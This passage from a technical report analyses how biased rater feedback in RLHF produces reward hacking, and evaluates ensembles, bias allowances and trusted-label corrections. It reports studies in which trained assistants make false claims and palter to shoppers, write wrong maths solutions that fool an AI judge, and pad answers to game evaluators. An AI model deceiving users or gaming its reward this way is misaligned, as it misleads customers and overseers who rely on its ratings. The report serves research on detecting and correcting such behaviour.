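A shopping assistant offers a cleaner test of false statements, because researchers can control exactly what it knows. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated marketplace where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant sees a table of features, while the customer sees at most the price. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it.

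Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the rater, and compared pairs of conversations before the customer found out whether the purchase was suitable. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 10,000 of these comparisons. They separately scored the true value of each outcome as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product.

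Customers' satisfaction rose throughout training, while the true value of their purchases fell until it was negative on average. When the simulated rater learned the outcome of the purchase before judging, satisfaction and true value both rose. As with the oracle control, what the model learned depended on what the evaluator knew.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then examined what the trained models claimed, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and created three versions. In the first, the assistant had information that the product had the feature the customer wanted. In the second, it had information that the product lacked the feature, and in the third it had no information. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that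 the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a false or unsupported claim by about 21 when the assistant had no information and by about 16 when it knew the claim was false. The reweighting formula gives factors of this size if such claims score about 3 points above the alternatives at a pressure of 1. The trained assistant still made the claim more often when it was true, but its statements depended much less on what it knew than they had before training.

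Liang and colleagues tested whether the model no longer knew the facts or had only stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. It is 0 when the claims always match the beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, while the beliefs changed much less. This suggests that the model still had the information but relied on it less when talking to customers.

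Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, became 57.8 points more common in the marketplace. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss this. In a regression on customers' outcomes, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after training.

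The effect was much smaller outside the marketplace. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that the researchers counted became about 8 to 10 points more common. On political questions the increases were 4 to 10 points. An AI judge labelled these cases, and human participants in a check often disagreed with one another about what counted. The trained models had seen only marketplace conversations, so these figures show how far misleading language spreads from one kind of task, not what broad training on varied preferences would do.

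Like Wen and colleagues' reward model, the simulated customer couldn't check the assistant's claims. The experiments therefore apply best to situations where people rate advice before they know how it turns out, which is common in shopping, travel and finance. They apply less to tasks where raters can verify the answer.

### A newer model with a fully informed judge

An experiment from August 2026 avoids the problem of missing information by showing the rater the whole problem and the whole visible solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The rater, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. The researchers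 knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

The study mainly tested a remedy, but its baseline, in which the model simply tries to satisfy the judge, bears on whether models learn to convince raters of wrong answers. The model's accuracy began slightly below the judge's own 67 per cent and rose to a peak of 72.6 per cent on problems it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers trained the same model on the correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3 per cent.

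The judge had all the information it needed to work out the answer but lacked the ability to use it, so Chandna and colleagues' objection about the missing stories doesn't apply. The model exploited an even weaker judge sooner. A developer without an answer key couldn't see the peak and would probably mistake the continuing rise in reward for progress.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to criticise solutions. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers suspect that this kind of training leads models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on mathematics rose under a weaker AI judge, even as its critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

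These results concern one AI judge that stayed the same throughout training. Human raters might notice a trick after seeing it repeatedly, or fall for different tricks. Developers can also update their reward models, and they don't usually choose a rater weaker than the model they are training. Weaker raters may become unavoidable, though, as models surpass the people who rate them.

### How large the effect is in standard pipelines

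The effect sizes are hard to compare because the experiments differ. The largest increase in false claims, in the simulated marketplace, came from training on one narrow task with a rater who couldn't check anything. Re-running the reading task with the full story available produced a large gain in accuracy. Standard pipelines probably fall between these cases, since they mix tasks that raters can check with tasks they can't.

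Commercial training also combines several reward signals, as OpenAI's account shows. Tests that run code or compare an answer with a known solution penalise convincing errors directly, which should reduce the effect on those tasks. They give no protection on advice, open-ended research or long summaries, where raters' approval may be the only signal. The effect could therefore be small on average but still large on the tasks that are hardest to check.

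Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because developers who read a sample of answers are also raters and can be fooled by the same arguments. Wen and colleagues make this point about their own field, and add that popular rankings rely on votes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each comparison. In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings were misleading, and the testers who had doubts could not say exactly what was wrong.

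The critics' re-run did not include human raters, and adding them would be the most informative next experiment. The corrected model still answered 28 per cent of its questions wrongly. Raters with the full story could judge those answers alongside the wrong answers the model gave before RLHF. If they accepted the later errors much more often, RLHF would have made errors more convincing even in the corrected pipeline. If they accepted both about equally often, the increase that Wen and colleagues measured on this task would probably have come from the missing stories.

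## Can pessimism be widened to allow for rater bias?

A pessimistic algorithm protects against bad choices only if its confidence set contains the true reward. Rater bias breaks this condition because, as biased labels accumulate, the set shrinks around the reward the labels reflect instead of the true one. Developers could try to fix this by training several reward models and treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. They could also assume a limit on how far the labels are from the truth and widen the set to match.

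### Penalising disagreement among reward models

Finding the worst case over a full confidence set is too hard for large neural networks, so developers often use an ensemble instead, training several reward models separately for the same task. They score each answer by the lowest score any model gives it, or by the average score minus the standard deviation. An answer that only some of the models overrate then gets a low score.

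Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Helping or Herding?* and found that an ensemble of reward models still makes the errors that all its members share. They trained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each version. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries that stay faithful to a document.

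The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, but they diverged on answers that optimisation had selected. For Reddit summaries and assistant answers, two models with different initial training chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The labels did little to determine the scores of unusual answers, and pessimism should handle this kind of uncertainty.

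Ensembles of five reward models helped. With best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries, the average 3-billion-parameter reward model chose a better summary than the starting policy's on 85.3 per cent of prompts. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3 per cent, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90 per cent. Plain averaging usually did as well as the more cautious scoring rules, so most of the gain came from cancelling out individual models' errors and little came from pessimism.

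During reinforcement learning, the policies still learned habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the labelled data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. Summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers.

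Rater bias can explain only some of these habits. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training magnified both preferences. They showed no such preference for lists, so that habit probably came from an error the reward models shared on answers unlike those in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to understate their uncertainty far from the training data. The paper's win rates come from other AI models, one of them trained on the same labels, and these models may miss errors that a person would catch.

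The persuasive wrong answer from earlier in the report shows why an ensemble does not protect against biased labels. Answer A is correct and answer B is wrong, but raters prefer B 62 per cent of the time, so B's label reward is 0.5 higher. If five reward models each learn from their own 10,000 comparisons, their estimates of B's lead will cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty leaves B ahead by 0.48. More labels bring the estimates closer together, which shrinks the penalty further.

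### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this into a general result. They divide each judge's score for an answer into the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt and an error that varies between answers. The constant doesn't matter when choosing between answers to the same prompt. In the simplest version of their model, the error has a part c that all judges share and a part u that is specific to each judge. For an ensemble of J judges,

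variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Adding judges reduces only the judge-specific part of the error in their average score, and only that part produces disagreement. A panel of four judges with a shared error variance of 0.04 and a judge-specific variance of 1 has a disagreement of 0.75, and its average has an error variance of 0.29. Swapping the two variances lowers disagreement to 0.03 but raises the error variance to 1.01, so the panel that agrees far more closely is much less accurate.

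Scores cannot identify error that all judges share. If any function h of the answers that averages zero over the candidates is added to the true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Anything computed from the scores, including disagreement between judges, also stays the same. For example, if every judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.5, B may be the better answer, or it may be worthless and overrated by 1.5 by every judge.

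*BA-DPO* (2026) models a separate bias for each human rater and proves that a policy can absorb the bias that raters share into its implicit reward. The policy cannot absorb the differences between raters, because its input doesn't include who will judge the answer. Training therefore passes on the shared bias, which comparing raters with one another would miss.

The more candidate answers there are to choose from, the more the raters' shared error can inflate the score of the one selected. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-N selection with errors whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution. If the variance of the average score's error is at most v, then apart from the constant for the prompt, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · ln N) on average. Its true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that on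 average. With v = 1, the first limit is 2.4 for 16 answers, 3.3 for 256 and 4.7 for 65,536.

This growth is slow but unbounded, and even a large ensemble can't reduce v below the variance of the shared error. The limit is an upper bound, so actual errors may grow more slowly. In the A/B example, the error stops growing because no answer has a bias above 1.5. The result doesn't fully cover reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to the judges and may move to answers on which the assumption about errors fails.

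Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions per problem, and five reward models scored them. Selecting by average score gave a correct solution on 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 had at least one correct candidate. Using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13, a difference too small to be meaningful. Single judges were 2.8 percentage points less likely than ensembles to pick a correct solution. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3 per cent of its attempts right, so the gaps might differ with a stronger one.

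In a separate test, averaging four judges reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Noise in that reference affects every judge's measured error, so it looks like shared error. They show that using two references with unrelated errors would remove this distortion, and derive a bound on the shared error from two such references. With 80 pairs of solutions, the bound was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

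### An ensemble that collapsed

Longer training against an ensemble can undo the early gains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 on GSM8K without using the correct answers. They showed each solution to an evaluator model, asked it "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, nearly matching a model trained on the correct answers.

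When training continued well past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with empty phrases about the answer being the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers suspect the evaluator is biased towards answering yes.

They then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the model in training and frozen versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the average reward equals that of a single evaluator at 31 per cent. One evaluator's low probability could therefore have blocked a bad solution, but the model found solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator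 the correct answer, which came from outside the ensemble, on 1 per cent of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

### Enlarging the set for corrupted labels

A confidence set can contain the true reward despite rater bias if developers widen it by an amount that doesn't shrink with more labels. Mandal and colleagues show how with an algorithm that tolerates an attacker who alters a fraction ε of the labelled pairs by changing the rater's choice, the description of the answers or both.

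The algorithm looks for the best-fitting 1 − ε of the data by alternately keeping the labels that are most probable under the current reward and refitting the reward to those labels. It then builds a confidence set of all reward functions that fit almost as well. In the earlier algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, the permitted loss of fit per label shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. Here it also includes a part proportional to ε, which stays the same however many labels there are. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the best worst case over this wider set.

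The ε term that remains in the bounds on the shortfall depends on how well the data cover the possible answers. If the data cover every direction in which rewards can vary, the term shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it shrinks in proportion to √ε or the fourth root of ε, so halving it requires cutting the share of altered labels to a quarter or a sixteenth of its original value. The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and they cover sequences of decisions as well as single answers.

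Better algorithms could shrink this term but not remove it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with numerical rewards instead of comparisons, proves a lower bound on the loss that corruption can cause. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves one that applies even to algorithms that are given the level of corruption. In both, the unavoidable loss grows with the share of corrupted data. The 2021 paper left open whether algorithms can improve on √ε when data cover only part of the possibilities.

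In the A/B example, raters prefer B in 62 per cent of comparisons. If developers allow for up to 12 per cent of the labels being altered, the unaltered share could be as low as 50 per cent, so a pessimistic algorithm has no reason to switch from A to B. The range includes the true preference of 27 per cent only if they allow for at least 35 per cent. An allowance of at least 12 but less than 35 per cent is therefore too small for the proof but still leads to the right decision.

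Developers can't use the labels to choose ε, because altered labels look the same as unaltered ones. The 2023 analysis requires the corruption level in its theory but tunes the corresponding setting in its experiments. Tuning works when researchers can measure true performance, which developers with only biased labels cannot do.

A single figure for ε also discards information about where raters err. Suppose 10 per cent of all comparisons resemble A against B, and raters judge the rest without bias. The bias then changes the equivalent of 3.5 per cent of all labels. An algorithm given only this figure must assume that every altered label could concern one kind of prompt. Any kind of prompt with less than 3.5 per cent of the comparisons could then have no genuine labels, and the algorithm would learn nothing about it.

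*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) widens the set differently, by training a policy for the worst case over all reward functions that have a given correlation with the learned reward. This set can include rewards that consistently differ from the raters' judgements. The developer again has to choose the correlation in advance, and the protection depends on the true reward lying in the set.

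### What an allowance for bias costs

The most direct way to widen the set is to assume a limit on the size of the bias. If developers assume that rater bias can favour one answer over another by at most 1.5, which is the actual bias towards B over A, they extend each interval for B's true advantage by 1.5 at both ends.

| Comparisons | Interval from labels alone | Interval with allowance | Choice with allowance |
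|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.78 to 1.78 | −2.28 to 3.28 | A |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −1.40 to 2.40 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | −1.04 to 2.04 | A |

Every interval now contains the true value of −1, and the algorithm keeps the correct answer however many labels it receives. But the allowance for bias also widens the intervals of good answers. Suppose a new answer D is correct and clearer than A, so that its true reward is 1 higher, and raters judge it without bias. D then wins 73 per cent of its comparisons with A. Even with unlimited labels, its interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the algorithm rejects it.

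With unlimited labels, an answer can replace A only if its label reward is more than 1.5 higher, which means winning more than 82 per cent of comparisons. With only 100 comparisons, it needs 90 wins, whereas 60 would have been enough without the allowance. The next table shows how the required share changes with the allowance.

| Largest bias allowed for | Wins needed, with unlimited labels | B (wrong, wins 62%) | D (right, wins 73%) |
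|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% | accepted | accepted |
| 0.75 | more than 68% | rejected | accepted |
| 1.5 | more than 82% | rejected | rejected |
| 3 | more than 95% | rejected | rejected |

The last row applies if developers limit each answer's bias to between −1.5 and 1.5, because two answers can then differ in bias by up to 3.

An allowance of 0.75 looks ideal here only because of how these two answers happen to score. A wrong answer that is 0.5 worse than A and has a bias of 1.5 would also win 73 per cent of comparisons. Its labels would look exactly like D's, so no threshold could separate the two.

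An allowance of 1.5 raises the average true reward only if answers like B are more common than answers like D. With the allowance, the algorithm stays with A in both cases. Without it, the algorithm loses 1 point of true reward on each answer like B and gains 1 on each answer like D. If the two are equally common, the average is the same either way.

The allowance changes the worst case. The table assumes unlimited labels and a bias that favours one answer over another by at most 1.5.

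| Method | Largest loss compared with A | Largest shortfall from the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pessimism | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pessimism with an allowance of 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Ordinary pessimism can replace A with an answer that scores slightly higher on the labels but is actually 1.5 worse. The widened version never does this, but it can reject an answer that is almost 3 better than A if raters undervalue that answer by 1.5, so that it leads by just under 1.5 on the labels. Widening the set restores the assurance that training won't make the policy worse, but doubles the largest improvement that developers can miss.

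The assurance also depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives B in 10 per cent of its answers, the widened algorithm keeps that share at 10 per cent, because in the worst case A is 2 points worse than B. The algorithm stops training from making the error more common, but it can't correct errors the reference policy already makes.

### Partial identification in statistics

Statisticians and economists faced this problem long before preference-based alignment. Under partial identification, an analyst reports the range of values that fit the data and the stated assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until one value remains. More data narrow the range only up to a point, because part of its width comes from what the data cannot determine.

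In a typical case, doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look strong, and the medical records don't show how strong they looked. Patients who took the drug may then recover more often even if it does nothing. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, handle such unrecorded influences, called confounding, by assuming a limit, Γ, on their strength. Γ is the most by which an unrecorded factor could have multiplied or divided the odds that a patient received the treatment. They look for the treatment policy that improves on an existing one even in the worst case that Γ permits.

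The allowance for rater bias works in much the same way. A bias of 1.5 multiplies the odds that raters choose an answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. In both settings, the limit cannot be estimated from the data.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves the counterpart of the A/B result. If the range for a treatment's effect contains zero, the policy with the best worst-case improvement keeps the existing treatment. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a formula for the worst-case loss relative to an existing policy. Its method was the only one that stayed robust as confounding grew in its simulations, but the researchers controlled the strength of the confounding there, and language model developers can't control their raters' bias in the same way.

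Some earlier work by the economist Charles Manski set no limit on confounding. Kallus and Zhou call that approach highly conservative, and it would be for preference labels too. Xing proved that for any true rewards and any observed choices, some pattern of rater tendencies makes the two consistent. Without a limit on bias, therefore, only the reference policy is safe.

Manski's work also used a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. With unlimited labels and an allowance of 1.5, B's true advantage lies between −1 and 2. The largest possible regret is 2 for keeping A and 1 for choosing B, so the rule chooses B, the wrong answer. Because the allowance is equal in both directions, minimax regret picks whichever of two answers the labels favor, so it would not protect developers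 against rater bias if they turned to it because they found the worst-case rule too cautious.

Analysts can also calculate how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. B's lead over A would disappear with a bias of 0.5, while an answer that wins 95 per cent of comparisons would keep its lead unless the bias were at least 2.9. Developers wouldn't have to settle on a limit first, and the results would show them which of a model's apparent improvements most need an expert check.

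### Knowing where raters err

An allowance for rater bias would reduce performance less if developers needed it on only some prompts. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a case where feedback is biased only on a fraction α of prompts, called hard prompts. The paper compares two worlds whose true rewards differ only on these prompts, where the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. On hard prompts, a label favours the better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. The parameter ε is the strength of the bias, not the share of corrupted labels.

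Gaikwad concludes that after n labels, any method must lose at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε),

in one of the two worlds. The quantity γ is the average true reward at stake on the hard prompts, and κ measures how much one label tells a learner about which world is real. The bound falls towards zero as labels accumulate. The paper also claims that a developer who knows which prompts are hard can find the right policy by majority vote on them.

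The proof has a gap that changes what the result means. Take ε = 0.1 and a hard prompt with two answers. In the first world, the first answer is better, and raters pick it 60 per cent of the time. In the second world, the second answer is better, but raters pick it 40 per cent of the time, so they still pick the first answer 60 per cent of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds. The proof compares the chances that a label favours the better answer, 60 per cent and 40 per cent, but a learner cannot see which answer is better.

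When the labels are the same in both worlds, κ should be zero. The published bound is then still valid but much too weak, because the loss in one of the two worlds is at least γ/2 no matter how many labels there are. The majority vote also fails, because it returns the first answer in both worlds, and knowing that the prompt is hard doesn't tell the developer whether to trust or reverse the vote.

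The proof works if we read the setup differently, but that reading removes the bias. Suppose raters pick the first answer 60 per cent of the time in the first world and 40 per cent in the second. The distribution of labels then differs between the worlds, so enough labels will let us tell them apart. But raters favour the better answer in both worlds, so they are only noisy, and ordinary majority voting works.

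On this second reading, knowing which prompts are hard does save effort. With ε = 0.1, α = 5 per cent and a target loss of 1 per cent of γ, Gaikwad's formula requires about 230 labels on hard prompts. A developer would need about 4,600 prompts to find that many hard ones, and raters would have to label them all if the developer could not tell which were hard. Gaikwad presents the article as a working paper open to revision and critique.

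Knowing where raters err is also useful when the bias is real, because developers can limit the allowance to the prompts where they expect bias, although the paper doesn't give this reason. If raters can't check the answers to 10 per cent of prompts, an allowance of 1.5 on only those prompts would still block an answer like D there, but D could replace A on the other 90 per cent. On the flagged prompts, the policy would not change from its starting point until developers found another source of information.

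Those prompts can be hard to recognise. Gaikwad suggests training two preference models on separate data and flagging the prompts where they disagree, but by Afrin and Shihab's result, this would miss a bias that both sets of raters share. Gaikwad also suggests flagging prompts where a preference model's predictions fail on a held-out set. If the same raters labelled that set, the model would predict their biased choices well, and the check would miss the bias. Developers may do better to use what they know about the task, such as whether raters could run the code or read the source document.

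Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased one. In their setting, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and learns from the results. A biased user sometimes perceives a failure as a success. If this happens with half of all failures, an option that succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts appears to succeed in 70 per cent. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70 per cent of the time, so someone who sees only the choices can only guess which user is which.

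Biechy and colleagues show that an experiment can sometimes distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one. The observer makes an option the user favours fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but one with strong confirmation bias carries on, because they discount failures that contradict a firm belief. The method depends on the bias varying with the user's beliefs, and it can fail when the bias is fixed, as with a rater who always gives extra credit for confident wording. The results concern simple mathematical models of users, not people rating answers, but they suggest that developers would need to know something about the cause of a bias to design an experiment that reveals it.

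### When pessimism can address rater bias

Pessimism in its usual forms cannot address rater bias, because penalties for disagreement and confidence sets built from labels respond only to uncertainty that shows up in the labels or the scores. A shared bias does not show up as uncertainty in either.

Pessimism can be widened to allow for rater bias when developers have a sound limit on that bias from a source other than the preference labels. If they widen the set of plausible rewards to that limit, it contains the true reward and the original proof works again. With enough labels, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy in true reward, and it can improve on the reference wherever the raters' preference is too strong for the permitted bias to explain.

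A larger limit on rater bias leaves less room for improvement. Sharma and colleagues found that, other things equal, single features such as agreement with the user changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, or 0.24 in reward. An allowance of that size would block only answers that win fewer than 56 per cent of comparisons, which is a small loss. But an answer could combine several such features, and training favours the answers that raters overrate most. The limit has to hold for those answers, and their bias may be far larger than the bias measured on ordinary ones.

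No one has established a limit on rater bias towards persuasive answers to questions that raters cannot check. To be safe, developers would have to choose a large one, and at an allowance of 3 a new answer must win more than 95 per cent of comparisons. Pessimism would then address the bias, but only by blocking nearly every improvement as well, mainly on the questions where raters most need a better model's help.

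## What can correct biased labels?

Developers can correct rater bias, instead of only guarding against it, if they have outside evidence of true quality. This evidence could be a few labels from people they trust more, knowledge of which behaviours raters overrate, errors pointed out by a reviewer, or a record of what happened to users who followed the advice. Any error in the evidence carries over into the correction.

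### A small set of trusted labels

Careful human labels are scarce, but a small set of them can correct an estimate based on thousands of cheap AI labels. Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs, each with a confident and a cautious answer, and picks the confident one 62 per cent of the time. Experts and the judge then both label another 400 pairs. The judge picks the confident answer in 248 of them (62 per cent) and the experts in 208 (52 per cent). Subtracting the judge's 10-point excess gives a corrected estimate of 52 per cent for the large set.

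If the judge and the experts disagree on only those 40 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 points from the 400 expert labels alone. Without the judge, experts would have to label about 1,000 pairs to reach 1.6 points.

Statisticians call this technique prediction-powered inference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Their training loss, which measures how badly the policy fits the labels, is

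corrected loss = L_AI(N pairs) − [L_AI(n pairs) − L_human(n pairs)]

Each L is an average loss over a set of pairs, using either the AI's labels or people's. The bracketed term estimates how much the AI's bias distorts the loss. If the n human-labelled pairs came from a different model than the N others, Xia and colleagues reweight the human-labelled pairs to match the others.

Their theorem assumes that the policy class can represent the reward behind people's choices, and that the answers in the AI-labelled data had a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled data. The shortfall then shrinks roughly as √(1/N) + √(ν/n), plus a term for errors in the reweighting, where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, and ν is the share of pairs on which the AI and people disagree. If the AI disagrees with people a quarter as often, a quarter as many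 human labels are needed to keep the second term the same size.

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random and restored the original label on a fifth of the pairs. In one experiment, they used a small language model as the biased rater and a larger one in place of people. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won. The opponents and judges differ between rows.

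| Task | No correction | Corrected | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as rater | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77 to 92 per cent of the gap to fully trusted labels when the errors were random, but about 60 per cent when a real model made them. Random flips are an easy test because they never make a worse answer win more often than a better one. An answer that should win with probability p wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2p after the flips, which is above one half whenever p is above one half.

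Xia and colleagues also derive a method that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. In a test on summaries with two language models as the biased and the trusted rater, it raised the win rate only from 77.6 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent when all the labels were trusted. In both tests with a real model as the biased rater, the model that supplied the trusted labels also judged the final answers, so learning that model's biases would have counted as success.

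### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

A correction based on few human labels is noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that for methods like the one above, which remove the AI's bias completely, the noise generally can't fall below a level proportional to 1/n, however many AI labels developers add. Their own method leaves in some bias to get below that level. At each training step, it mixes three estimates of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model:

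step = a · g_human + b · g_AI,new + (1 − a − b) · g_AI,same

The estimate g_human comes from n human labels, g_AI,same from the AI's labels on the same pairs, and g_AI,new from its labels on many other pairs. If B is the size of the AI's bias in the gradient, the step has a bias of (1 − a)B. Setting a and b to 1 gives the full correction. When the AI has labelled a very large number of pairs, the average squared error is smallest at

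a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the variance in the human gradient that the AI's gradient cannot predict.

With S = 1 and n = 50, the smallest error without bias is 0.02. If B is 0.05, the best a is 0.11 and the error falls to about 0.002. If B is 0.5, the best a is 0.93 and the error falls only to 0.0185. The method therefore helps most when the AI's bias is small compared with the noise, but it then keeps most of that bias (89 per cent in the first case). Training can magnify the remaining bias. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a remaining bias of 0.1 in the reward gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by 2.7.

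Developers don't know B or S in advance, so the algorithm adjusts a and b during training, using labels from both people and the AI. Frankel and colleagues tested it on a reward model built from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. With human labels on 1 per cent of the data and 20 per cent of the AI labels flipped, the reward model matched people's choices on 77 per cent of new pairs. The best earlier method reached 70 per cent, and training on the human labels alone reached 64 per cent.

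The ABC-Align experiments also used real reward models as biased raters. One of these disagreed with people mainly over style, such as wordiness and formatting. With human labels on 5 per cent of the data, ABC-Align reached 73 to 78 per cent, and the best alternative reached 70 to 72 per cent. ABC-Align also reached 71 per cent with a randomly initialised rater that agreed with people half the time, compared with 66 per cent for human labels alone. That rater's labels carried no information about human preferences, so part of the gain probably comes from something else, such as smoother training steps.

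### When the trusted labels are biased too

In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues used correct answers as the trusted reference. They trained a model on school mathematics, checking 5 per cent of the problems against known answers and scoring the rest with a noisy reward model. The trained model solved 72.1 per cent of new problems, and the next-best method was 1.5 to 2 points behind at every share of checked problems tested. Their other language-model experiments, and the work of Xia and colleagues throughout, treat the preferences of people or an AI substitute as the truth, an assumption that rater bias makes doubtful.

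With enough data, a full correction converges to whatever the trusted raters prefer. In the running example, the correct answer A is better than the persuasive answer B by 1. If the trusted raters overrate B by 0.8, the corrected labels still favour A, so trusted raters can be somewhat biased and still lead to the right choice. If they overrate it by 1.2, the corrected labels favour B, and the small standard error makes that result look reliable.

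The trusted sample must also contain the errors that training will magnify. If the starting model gives a persuasive wrong answer once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 400 pairs, or 800 answers, has a 45 per cent chance of containing no such answers. Strong optimisation can still make them common. Developers can reduce this risk by having experts label answers from the trained model as well.

### Rewards built from named behaviours

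Developers who know which behaviours raters overrate can correct for those behaviours specifically, as Shapira and colleagues do with their penalty on agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, extend this idea to a whole reward model. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback.

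The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores on 89 of these items. The researchers kept these 89 mainly because scores on them varied enough in their experiments. They fitted the weights to rankings of candidate answers. The model they were about to train produced both the scores and the rankings, and it read the constitution before ranking.

Gaebler and colleagues found that the sycophancy item had a positive weight in the fit for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. They could see this because each behaviour has its own weight, whereas an ordinary reward model would have combined sycophancy with everything else. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy, used the new reward to pick the best candidate answers and fine-tuned three models on them.

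To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate a text after the user claimed to like it, and again after the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because scoring errors can make the more sycophantic answer look less sycophantic.

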